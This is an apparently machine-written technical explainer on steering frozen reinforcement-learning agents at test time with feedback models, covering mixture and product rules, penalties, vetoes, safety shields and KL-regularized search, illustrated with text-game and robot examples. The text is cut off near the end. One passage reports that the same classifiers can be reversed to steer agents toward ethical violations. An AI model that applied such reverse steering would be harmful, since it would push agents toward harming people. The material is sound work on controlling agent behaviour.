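# Steering a Trained Agent's Action Choices at Test Time with External Feedback Models

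## What test-time steering is

Test-time steering changes a trained agent's behavior without changing its parameters, the numbers learned in training. "Test time" means the period after training, when a system is in use. At each step, a second model scores the actions available to the agent, and the scores raise or lower the chance that the agent takes each one. Papers on game-playing agents mostly call the technique "policy shaping", the term Griffith and colleagues used in 2013 when they brought human feedback into an agent's choice of actions. Roboticists call it "policy steering", and a third name, "inference-time alignment", comes from research on language models.

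### One decision in a text game

He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, trained an agent to play "Machine of Death", a text game in which the player reads a passage and picks what to do next. In one scene, the player is standing in a shopping mall with four dollars in change. There is a fast food restaurant to the left and a UFO catcher (a claw machine) to the right, with a poster beside it. The exit is behind the player, and the Machine is in front. The player can choose any of these five things, and the trained agent rated them as follows.

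| Action | Action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Machine | 3.708 | 0.645 |
| UFO catcher | 2.646 | 0.223 |
| Fast food restaurant | 1.094 | 0.047 |
| Poster | 1.062 | 0.046 |
| Mall's exits | 0.900 | 0.039 |

The passage is the *state*, the information available to the agent when it decides. The agent draws one action at random according to the probabilities in the right-hand column, so it walks up to the Machine about two times in three and tries the UFO catcher a little more than one time in five. The game then returns a new passage and a new list, and the loop repeats. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same loop for all kinds of agents, in which the agent keeps an internal state, turns it into an action, receives an observation from the environment and updates the state.

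A *policy* is the rule that gives each action its probability in a given state. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, here a playthrough of the game. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives during a trajectory, and the goal of training is to find a policy that makes the total reward as large as possible. He et al. wrote the rewards for this game by hand. The rewards for endings range from −20, when the player is shot through the heart, to 30. Each earlier step has a small negative reward to discourage long playthroughs.

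Looking at the poster therefore earns no immediate reward, and neither does walking up to the Machine. The two actions can still be compared by their *action value*, or Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. He and colleagues discount delayed rewards, multiplying by 0.9 for each step of waiting. The values in the table are a neural network's estimates, learned over thousands of playthroughs, and they can be wrong. The finished agent averaged 11.2 points a game, while experienced human players averaged 16.0.

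The step from the middle column to the right-hand one is a formula called *softmax*. It multiplies each action value by a scale c, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum over all the actions:

P(a) = exp(c · Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q(b))

The results are always positive and add up to one, even when some of the scores are negative. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) shows scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 becoming 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. The scale affects how far apart the results are. He et al. used 1.0 for "Machine of Death" and 0.2 for a second game. At 0.2, the same five action values in the mall would give the Machine 0.28 and the UFO catcher 0.23, and a small outside adjustment could reverse their order.

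Another scene from the game shows why such a push is useful. The player and his companion Rachel have just fled a bar fight. When he slams the car door, the glove box pops open and reveals his gun. He can hide it in his jacket before Rachel sees it, which the agent values at 21.885, or leave it where it is, which the agent values at 1.915. With a scale of 1.0, softmax gives leaving the gun a probability of about two in a billion. The hand-written rewards cover only whether the character survives, how the friendship develops and whether he overcomes his fear, so the action values can reflect nothing else. Someone who would prefer that the agent not hide weapons from its friends can't build that preference into the values without writing new rewards and training the agent again.

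### The four parts of a steering system

A steering system consists of a base policy, a set of candidate actions, a feedback model and a rule that combines them. The *base policy* is the trained agent with its parameters fixed, or "frozen". The *feedback model* is a separate model that scores the candidates. The rule produces the final distribution over actions, called the *steered policy*.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, built a system in which all four parts are easy to see. The base policy is a descendant of the network that He and colleagues designed, trained only to score points on games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with ethical labels on the choices. The candidates are the choices that the game lists. The feedback model is a set of classifiers, one for each attribute such as killing or deception, that estimate from the text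 of a scene and a choice whether the choice has that attribute. The rule is a weighted average of the agent's probabilities and the classifiers', with the weights set by a number α between 0 and 1, called the *steering strength*. At 0 the agent plays as it was trained. At 1 only the classifiers' probabilities count, so a result at that setting measures the classifiers and not how well the trained agent can be steered. Other systems multiply the two sets of probabilities, choose the highest-scoring candidate, or remove bad candidates.

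Text games provide a list of candidate actions, but a robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, so the usual approach is to draw a handful of samples from the base policy and score those. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem as choosing, from K action plans sampled from the base policy, the one whose expected outcome best fits the task description. *Bel* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a phone or computer screen. It takes the action the agent would otherwise execute, adds N sampled alternatives, and merges near-duplicates (such as two taps in the same cell of a 100 × 100 grid) before scoring. It replaces the agent's original action only when another candidate scores higher.

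The candidates need not all come from the base policy. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) gives its feedback model 13 candidates at each steering step. Five are short action sequences sampled from the robot's policy, and the other eight are predefined movements: left, right, up, down, forward, backward, open the gripper and close the gripper. The predefined movements help when the gripper is next to an object but none of the sampled actions would reach it. Because they also let the robot do things its policy did not propose, a gain in performance may come partly from the added movements and only partly from the feedback model's scores.

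### What can serve as a feedback model

A harm classifier of the kind Mujtaba and colleagues use evaluates one choice in one scene. It can flag a choice that involves killing, but not a harmless-looking choice that leads to a killing three scenes later.

A learned value function accounts for later rewards, because an action's value includes all the reward expected to follow it. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) need this property in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, since fairness between several parties depends on how much each has received over the whole trajectory. Their feedback model is a critic (a network that estimates action values) for fairness. Its input includes a running total of each party's rewards, so the same action can score well or badly depending on who has received less so far.

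In robotics, the feedback model often has two parts: a *world model* that predicts what would happen if the robot carried out an action, and a judge that scores the prediction. Cui and colleagues observe that most work on policy steering follows this pattern because, while a language model's candidate answer can go straight to a judge, nobody can tell how good a robot's movement is before the robot makes it. Their world model predicts the next camera images for each candidate, and a value model adds up the apparent progress from image to image. Wu and colleagues separate prediction from judgement for a related reason. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are fairly good at common-sense judgements, such as whether a guest would want a gripper inside a cup of water. But their training included almost no raw motor commands, so they cannot predict from those commands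 where the gripper will end up.

General-purpose language models can also do the judging. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) compares short continuations of a game or task in two ways. When the agent's value estimate is available, it scores each continuation by adding the reward collected over H steps to the discounted value of the state where the continuation stopped. Otherwise, a program describes each continuation in text, and a language model returns the number of the one it prefers without seeing the agent's probabilities or other internals.

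Finally, the feedback can come from a person. In *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions*, Wang (2025) treats a frozen robot policy as a fixed set of skills and lets the user switch between them or correct a motion while the robot is working.

Wan, Yue and colleagues surveyed roughly 150 such scoring mechanisms for robots in *No Free Checker* (2026). They call these mechanisms verifiers and define them as anything that maps a context and a candidate to a score. They compare them on availability (how easily, early and often scores can be obtained) and credibility (how well a high score reflects success at the task). Human judgement is the most direct measure of the task but the hardest to collect. Scores that a policy computes about itself take almost no extra effort to obtain, but they measure how familiar an action looks to the policy, so a familiar-looking failure can score well.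 Learned models fall in between. This pattern comes from comparing published methods rather than from one controlled experiment, though there is no obvious reason it wouldn't also apply to text games or screen agents. Steering needs a score at every step, which pushes designers towards the more available verifiers.

### Why steer instead of retraining

The plainest reason to steer an agent rather than retrain it is that retraining takes time and data. Mujtaba and colleagues had to train a separate agent for each game, which took several hours per game, so they evaluated on ten of the benchmark's thirty test games. Repeating the training for every change of ethical priorities would multiply that time. Wang makes the same complaint about robots, where fine-tuning for each use requires collecting new data.

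People also want different things from an agent. Mujtaba and colleagues point out that values vary across cultures, communities and applications, while training-time methods tend to build in one fixed set. Siddique and colleagues imagine a single base policy that serves many clients with different ideas of fairness, or a new regulation that takes effect before anyone can retrain the policy. With steering, each client could use the same agent with a different feedback model or steering strength.

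An operator can also easily change the steering strength, raising it for one task, lowering it for the next, or setting it to zero to restore the original agent immediately. Steering can push an agent towards ethical violations as well as away from them. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the sign on the same classifiers and steered agents trained with an ethical penalty back towards violations.

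Wu and colleagues also argue that a trained policy may fail even when it has learned the right behaviour. A robot that has learned from many demonstrations may know how to pick up a mug by the handle and by the rim, and may fail only because it chooses the rim too often. Selecting the right behaviour should then take less data than teaching it again. The argument assumes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, that the base policy can produce the correct behaviour at all.

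Steering requires no further training of the agent, but the feedback model usually needs training. Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on labelled scenes from MACHIAVELLI's training games. An attribute like killing had nearly 100 positive examples and close to 20,000 negative ones, so they trained each classifier on equal numbers of the two. Siddique and colleagues trained their critic on recorded runs of the base policy. Wu and colleagues trained a world model on the robot's successes and failures, then fine-tuned a vision-language model to interpret its predictions. Cui and colleagues used no data from their test environment, but every component had already been trained at large scale elsewhere. Steering saves training because feedback models can be reused. Each game needs its own agent, but one classifier for deception can be used in every game, including games it wasn't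 trained on.

There are exceptions. *Branch-and-Commit* gets its value estimate from a component the agent already has, and its language-model judges receive no task-specific training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores each step using both a language-model agent trained with reinforcement learning and the reference policy for that training, without a separate reward model.

### Where the boundary runs

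Four other techniques aim at similar results and differ in what they change.

- *Prompting* changes the input. One of the comparison agents in the MACHIAVELLI trials is a language model whose prompt tells it to be altruistic, not to lie and not to be greedy.
- *Activation steering* edits hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside a network. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) defines it as intervening on internal activations while the model computes its output, without updating parameters.
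- *Test-time training* changes the parameters while the system is in use. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) takes a trained critic, which could have ranked candidate actions, and uses it to adjust the policy's own weights.
- *Reward shaping* acts during learning, by altering the reward so that a different policy comes out. A close relative is the "artificial conscience" agent in the MACHIAVELLI trials: a penalty lowers the action value of choices that a harm model flags, but only while the agent is still learning.

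*PromptCD* (2026) divides language model steering in nearly the same way, by whether a method changes the prompt, the internal activations or the probabilities of the next piece of text. Steering an agent's action choices corresponds to the third, with whole actions in place of pieces of text.

Some systems are borderline cases. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic and leaves the agent frozen, but it belongs with prompting because the agent receives the critique as text and no rule adjusts the action probabilities. The method in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It adjusts the probabilities of actions that a frozen language model proposes, using credits earned in earlier attempts at the same task. In the last few attempts, it replays stored action sequences where they fit, without consulting the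 language model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that leave a lasting change in a model's state from methods that only use more computation on the current decision, and it counts external memory as part of the state. By that standard, Sun and colleagues' system learns at test time. However, its parameters stay fixed, and the credits act as a feedback model while the language model is still proposing actions.

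## How feedback changes action probabilities

Suppose an agent in a text game meets a guard and can attack him, lie to him, or walk away. The base policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A harm classifier scores the same actions, and softmax turns its scores into a second distribution of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The agent can take only one action, so a rule has to combine the two distributions. Attacking remains the most likely action if the rule averages them equally, but lying becomes the most likely if it multiplies them.

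### Averaging and multiplying

The weighted average that Mujtaba and colleagues use is called the *mixture rule*:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_base(a) + α · P_feedback(a)

With the steering strength α at 0.5, the action probabilities in the example become 0.375, 0.275 and 0.35. Attacking is still the most likely action, although the classifier gave it a probability of only 0.05. Walking away becomes more likely than attacking only when α exceeds about 0.52.

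In a mixture, every action keeps at least (1 − α) times its base probability. At α = 0.5, the probability of attacking cannot fall below 0.35, even if the classifier gives it zero. A mixture also changes the action probabilities when the feedback contains no information. If the classifier can't tell the three choices apart and gives each a third, an equal mixture gives 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22, which is closer to picking at random. In the trials by Mujtaba and colleagues, the trained agent committed about 62% more ethical violations than an agent that picked at random. So even a useless classifier could reduce violations, and a reduction under a mixture is weak evidence about the classifier unless it is compared with the reduction from uninformative scores.

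Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, the 2013 paper behind the name, multiplied the two distributions instead. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, write this *product rule* out in full:

π(a) = P_base(a) · P_feedback(a) / Σ_b P_base(b) · P_feedback(b)

The three products are 0.035, 0.07 and 0.06. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.21, 0.42 and 0.36. Lying is the most likely action because both models give it a middling probability, while each of the other actions gets a very low probability from one of them. If the feedback is the same for every action, the product equals the base policy after normalization. If either model gives an action zero probability, its product is also zero. Unlike a mixture, a product therefore can't restore an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

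Griffith and colleagues had a specific reason to multiply. Multiplying is the Bayes-optimal way to combine two sources that are conditionally independent, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, the errors of one source tell you nothing about the errors of the other. In their system, both distributions estimated the same thing, namely how probable it is that each action is the best one. The agent's estimate came from sampling its uncertain action values many times and counting how often each action came out on top. The human estimate came from "right" and "wrong" labels. If a label is correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is optimal is

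C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

before a further adjustment for the assumption that each state has only one best action. With C = 0.8, one net "right" label gives 0.80 and three give 0.98. With C = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and the answer stays at 0.5 however many there are. The reliability of the feedback thus sets how much it counts, and nobody has to tune a separate steering strength.

This argument does not apply to the guard, where one distribution reflects game points and the other reflects harm, so they do not estimate the same fact. Multiplying them may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

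Later work does not clearly distinguish the two rules. Mujtaba and colleagues cite Griffith's paper for their method but describe that method as a convex combination, or weighted average, which Griffith's method is not. In the example, the agent attacks 37.5% of the time under one rule and 21% under the other, and success with one rule is not evidence for the other.

Multiplying the base policy's action probabilities by the feedback probabilities gives no control over how strongly the feedback counts, so Harrison and colleagues divide the feedback scores by a temperature τ before applying softmax. A low temperature concentrates the feedback distribution on its top action, and a high one flattens it until the combined probabilities match the base policy's. Their agent was still learning, and they raised τ over time so that it relied on advice early and on its own experience later.

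### Adding scores to the base policy

Feedback models often produce scores, such as an estimated value, and not probabilities. *Exponential reweighting* uses the scores directly:

π(a) ∝ P_base(a) · exp(λ · s(a))

Here s(a) is the action's score, λ is the steering strength, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. At λ = 0 the base policy is unchanged. As λ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring action among those the base policy gives nonzero probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives this as the general form for steering a frozen language model one piece of text at a time. Siddique and colleagues apply it to whole actions and derive it as the best trade-off between a higher score and staying close to the base policy.

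The product rule is the special case in which the score is the logarithm of the feedback probability and λ = 1. In the guard example, raising λ to 2 gives action probabilities of 0.03, 0.39 and 0.58, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. Varying λ can produce anything from no steering, at λ = 0, to near-total control by the feedback model, at large λ.

An older, related method called *action biasing* adds weighted feedback to the action values and takes the action with the highest total. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of learning from human feedback, Poole and Lee (2021) write this as argmax [Q(s, a) + βh(s, a)], where h is the feedback and β its weight. Because the agent always takes the top action, feedback has no effect on its choice until it gives a different action the highest total, and then the agent switches to that action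 completely.

A *fixed penalty* also changes the action values, but only for actions whose harm score passes a threshold τ:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − g · 1[harm(a) > τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced this rule for 25 text adventure games and used a language model fine-tuned on moral judgements as the scorer. The paper sets g to 10 and describes this value as large enough that it "effectively bans" the flagged actions.

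Whether a penalty of 10 effectively bans an action depends on the softmax scale and the gaps between action values. Under softmax with scale c, a penalty of g multiplies the odds of an action by exp(−c · g). With c = 1, a penalty of 10 cuts the odds by a factor of about 22,000, so the agent almost never attacks the guard. With c = 0.2, which He and colleagues used for one of their two games, the odds fall only by a factor of about 7, and the agent still attacks 24% of the time. A large gap in value can also outweigh the penalty. In the glove-box scene from "Machine of Death", where the scale is 1, the agent valued hiding the gun about 20 points above leaving it where it was. After a penalty of 10, hiding it would still lead by about 10 points, and the agent would leave the gun alone less than once in 20,000 times.

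In the Jiminy Cricket games, applying a threshold to the harm probability helped, even though it discards information about how bad an action is. Subtracting ten times the raw harm probability, with no threshold, gave an average immorality score of 2.42, against 1.90 with the threshold and 3.13 with no steering. The agents also completed less of the games without the threshold (3.08% against 3.64%). The threshold probably helped because the moral classifier was noisy. It was right on only 63.4% of a hard test set, so many small differences between its scores meant nothing. However, these agents trained with the penalty in place, so the comparison doesn't directly show the effect of adding it to a finished agent.

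### Switching control and choosing among samples

Another method, *control sharing*, has the agent follow a policy derived from feedback with probability β and its own policy the rest of the time. If the feedback policy samples from its full distribution, this is equivalent to the mixture rule, since choosing between the policies at random gives a weighted average of their action probabilities. Griffith and colleagues tested a version in which the feedback policy always takes the action with the best feedback. At β = 0.5, that version gives probabilities of 0.35 for attacking, 0.10 for lying and 0.55 for walking away.

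*Recovery RL* (2020) switches policies based on risk, whereas a coin flip overrides the base policy as often in harmless scenes as in dangerous ones. A critic estimates the probability, discounted for delay, that the proposed action will lead to a violation later. If the estimate is above a limit ε, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce that risk, acts instead of the task policy. Suppose that attacking the guard exceeds the limit and that the recovery policy would walk away. The probability of attacking then falls from 0.70 to 0, the probability of walking away rises from 0.10 to 0.80, and the remaining action stays at 0.20.

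The critic may be wrong about an unfamiliar situation, so *SEVI* (2026), a system for physical robots, sets limits on both estimated risk and the critic's uncertainty. If a proposed action exceeds either limit, a recovery policy takes over until the task policy's proposals are back within both. The recovery policy learns from recorded corrections rather than by trial and error, because experimenting close to a failure can break the robot.

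*Best-of-N selection* draws N candidates from the base policy and executes the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* traces it to work on language models by Stiennon, Nakano and others. N does the job of a steering strength. At N = 1 the agent follows the base policy. For larger N, the agent attacks the guard only if every single draw is an attack, which has probability 0.7^N. Two draws give 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19. Four give 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34, close to the product rule, and ten give 0.03, 0.32 and 0.65. A good action that the base policy rarely proposes remains hard to reach. If its base probability is 1%, it turns up among ten draws less than one time in ten. (For robot motions, which form no finite list, some systems also push a motion in the direction that raises its score.)

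### Vetoes and shields

A veto sets the probability of a rejected action to zero and rescales the rest. Vetoing the attack leaves probabilities of 0 for attacking, 0.67 for lying and 0.33 for walking away. The agent is still twice as likely to lie as to walk away, because the feedback only determines which actions remain.

The most developed form of veto is the *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places it either before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. A shield placed after the agent works on an already trained agent, which needs no information about the shield. If the agent supplies a ranking of actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, which preserves more of the agent's preferences than substituting an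 arbitrary safe action.

A shield differs from a harm classifier with a cut-off because it plans ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but an overflow may then be unavoidable, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 liters. An algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment and computing every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of these states, so at least one safe action is always available.

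The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment, which can be coarse, allows for everything the real environment might do. The shield would fail if the tank sometimes filled at 3 liters a second, faster than the model allows. Text games and household robots rarely come with such models, and a classifier that looks at one choice at a time offers no such guarantee. It can let the agent reach a scene where every choice is a violation, and a strict veto then leaves the agent with no available action.

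The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows any action that can keep the agent safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose safety is within κ of the safest available action's.

A softer kind of shield scales each action down according to its risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), the rule is

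π(a) = P_base(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ_b P_base(b) · P(safe | b)

This is the product rule with safety estimates in place of a feedback distribution. Safety estimates of 0.08, 0.58 and 1.00 for the three choices reproduce the earlier product of 0.21, 0.42 and 0.36. If every estimate is 0 or 1, the rule becomes an ordinary veto. The paper proves that the shielded policy is never less safe than the base policy by these estimates, but the proof does not cover errors in the estimates themselves. In the example, shielding raises the average estimated chance of a safe action from 0.28 to 0.63.

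*Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), which extends these shields to several agents, notes that a soft shield still occasionally allows unsafe actions. The shield also responds only to how safe the actions are relative to each other. If all three safety estimates were ten times lower, the steered policy would be identical, even though every action would now be dangerous. The basic version judges only the next action. Its designers can build later steps into the safety rules, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that writing them out exactly may be cumbersome.

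Here is the guard example under each rule:

| Rule | Attack | Lie | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Exponential reweighting by log feedback, λ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Penalty of 10 on attacking, softmax scale 1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Penalty of 10 on attacking, softmax scale 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
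| Control sharing, β = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Switch to recovery policy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best of 4 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Veto of attacking | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

### Making the scores comparable

A critic's score has different units from the action value or log probability it is added to. Scores from 0 to 1 will hardly move an agent whose action values differ by 20, while scores in the hundreds will override those values every time. Siddique and colleagues therefore standardize the critic's scores in each state to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the available actions. This lets them use the same steering strength with any critic.

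Standardizing scores within each state removes the information about how much is at stake. Suppose attacking, lying and walking away score −20, −10 and 0, while in another scene three choices that differ only in politeness score −0.02, −0.01 and 0. After standardization, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With λ = 1 and the same base policy, the action probabilities are 0.28, 0.27 and 0.46 in both scenes. The raw scores would have made walking away from the guard nearly certain in the first scene and barely changed the probabilities in the second.

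The effect is even stronger with only two choices, because the standardized scores are always −1 and +1, however small the original difference. A tiny error in the critic can then change the probabilities as much as a life-or-death difference between the actions. Standardized scores for three actions can also never differ by more than 2.45, so at λ = 1 even the most alarming feedback can change the relative odds of two actions by a factor of at most about 12. Dividing by a single constant measured over many states would avoid both problems, but feedback would then have very little effect in most states.

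*GEM* (2026), a method for agents trained on recorded data, instead standardizes the base policy's log-probabilities across a set of sampled candidate actions. It then adds each action's standardized log-probability to a cautious estimate of its value and executes the action with the highest total. This preserves the size of differences in value but removes information about the base policy's confidence, so a policy that is almost certain of one action can affect the choice as much as one that rates the candidates almost equally.

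Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so it needs no common units. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) relies on this when it notes that ranking answers by a score or by its logarithm selects the same answer. But a ranking doesn't show how bad an answer is either.

Mujtaba and colleagues put the raw outputs of each classifier through softmax. This preserves the size of the differences between choices but not their overall level, so a scene in which every choice kills someone looks the same as a scene in which no choice does. To steer on several attributes at once, they average the resulting distributions:

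P_feedback(a) = (1/N) · Σ_i softmax(s_i · C_i(a))

C_i(a) is the output of the classifier for attribute i, and s_i is −1 to reduce the attribute or +1 to increase it.

Averaging the classifiers' distributions lets attributes cancel each other. If the only choices are to kill the guard or to lie to him, and the operator wants less of both, the killing classifier might give 0.02 to killing and 0.98 to lying, while the deception classifier gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each, which provides no guidance. If the agent can also walk away, which neither classifier flags, equally confident classifiers give an average of about 0.25 each for killing and lying and only 0.50 for walking away, because an action that one classifier rejects still receives probability from the other. Multiplying the two distributions would give walking away 0.96.

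Averaging also dilutes each classifier's influence, since with N attributes in a mixture of strength α, each classifier has a weight of α/N. Both effects can occur in the MACHIAVELLI games, where Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. On a scale where random play scores 100, steering at α = 0.5 against physical harm alone reduced it to 85. When they steered against deception as well, physical harm was 100, and deception rose from 79 to 90. Most of this loss could be due to dilution. With physical harm as the only target, the score was 104 at α = 0.2 and 90 at α = 0.4, so halving the classifier's weight to 0.25 would probably give a score near 100 even without a second target.

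### Risk over a whole run

A small probability of harm at each step adds up. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the chance per step would have to be below about 0.26%.

Mixtures are badly suited to keeping an action rare over repeated encounters, since every action keeps at least a share (1 − α) of its base probability. If an agent met the guard 20 times, each time with a base probability of 0.70 for attacking, α would have to exceed 0.996 to keep the chance of at least one attack below 5%, even with a classifier that gave attacking zero. At that α, the trained agent's own probabilities have almost no effect on any of its choices. Exponential reweighting meets the same limit if the weighted score of attacking is about 6.8 below the scores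 of the other two actions. With scores standardized in each state, that requires a steering strength of about 3.2, which would also apply to the politeness scene.

Vetoing actions with a risk limit at each step does not control the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) considers a common type of shield that blocks an action if it raises the risk of eventual disaster too far above the lowest risk achievable. In one example with a total risk limit of 10%, the shield allows two risky actions, one after the other. Each passes the shield's test, but together they exceed the limit. Whether the later action is safe depends on what the agent did earlier, which a shield without memory can't take into account.

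Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with memory, can both keep the total risk under a set limit for every agent and leave alone every agent that already respects the limit. In their counterexample, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. When the agent is in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. The shield therefore has to block the fatal action to be safe, even if the agent would have chosen the safe action in the second room and so was within the limit.

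Each of the shields that remain possible has a drawback. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It tracks the risk taken so far and allows only the safest actions once that risk reaches the limit. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about every path the agent did not take, and it turned out to permit no more than a classical shield that tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues also built shields that start strict and permit more as they process recorded runs. These shields keep the total risk under the limit, within the assumed model, and block much less than the pessimistic kind, but they can need a large number of recorded runs before they permit much.

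## What theory says must hold for steering to help

Among all policies equally far from the base policy, exponential reweighting achieves the highest average score. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ P_base) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a) / P_base(a))

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the steered policy's probability to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the steered policy takes. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the guard example, where the base policy attacks with a probability of 0.70, vetoing the attack gives a KL divergence of 1.20. Reversing the order of the two policies would make the divergence infinite in this example, because the base policy often takes an action that the steered policy never takes.

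### The best policy at a given distance

Suppose the feedback model scores attacking 0, lying 1 and walking away 2. A designer wants a high average score but puts a price of 1/λ on each unit of KL divergence. The quantity to maximize is

F(π) = Σ_a π(a) · s(a) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ P_base)

Write π* for the exponentially reweighted policy, and Z for the sum that rescales it:

π*(a) = P_base(a) · exp(λ · s(a)) / Z

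Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(a) = (1/λ) · [ln(π*(a) / P_base(a)) + ln Z]

Putting this back into F, the terms with P_base cancel, leaving

F(π) = (1/λ) · [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so F is largest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Any other policy as far from the base policy as π* has the same distance penalty, so its lower F must come from a lower average score. Siddique and colleagues set a limit on the distance and reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, where the limit determines λ.

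The table compares three other rules with exponential reweighting at the same distance. The mixture here moves about 35% of the probability to walking away.

| Rule | KL divergence | Average score | Exponential reweighting at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.34 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Veto of attacking | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.62 |

The proof assumes that the score measures what the designer wants. Exponential reweighting achieves a higher average score than the veto, but the agent still attacks 9% of the time, so a designer who can't accept any attacks should use the veto. If the score is wrong, the result is also worse than it looks, because the formula is then the most efficient way to optimize for the wrong objective.

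### An earlier use in games

Game-playing programs used the same trade-off before most of the work on steering agents. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but also play like people. They took a policy trained to imitate human moves, kept it frozen, and used search (looking ahead through possible continuations) to estimate how good each move was. A penalty on KL divergence kept the final choice close to the imitation policy.

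In chess, the imitation policy for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, but search that gave much less weight to the imitation policy lowered it to 52.4%. With suitable settings, the policy with search also won more than 85% of its games against the imitation policy alone.

For Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, Jacob and colleagues designed the piKL-hedge algorithm. Over many rounds of search, its policy approaches the human policy multiplied by the exponential of each action's average payoff divided by the penalty weight. In a mixed pool of programs, it scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for search without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitation policy. Nearly all of the gain in strength therefore came from search. The standard error on each search result is 0.7 points, so the pool doesn't clearly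 show that the penalty added any strength. The penalty made play more human: at the same setting, the program predicted human moves about 6% better than unpenalized search. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) kept the penalty and combined it with further training.

Search in chess and Go uses the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, which gives a different formula. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

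### Scores have to count what happens later

In a game with many steps, a policy that chooses the best-scoring action at each step may do poorly over the whole run. Suppose a player can steal a guard's key or leave it. A harm classifier scores stealing the key as 1 and leaving it as 0. Without the key, though, there is a 50% chance that guards later corner the player, who then has to kill three of them, for a harm of 3. The expected total harm is 1 for stealing the key and 1.5 for leaving it.

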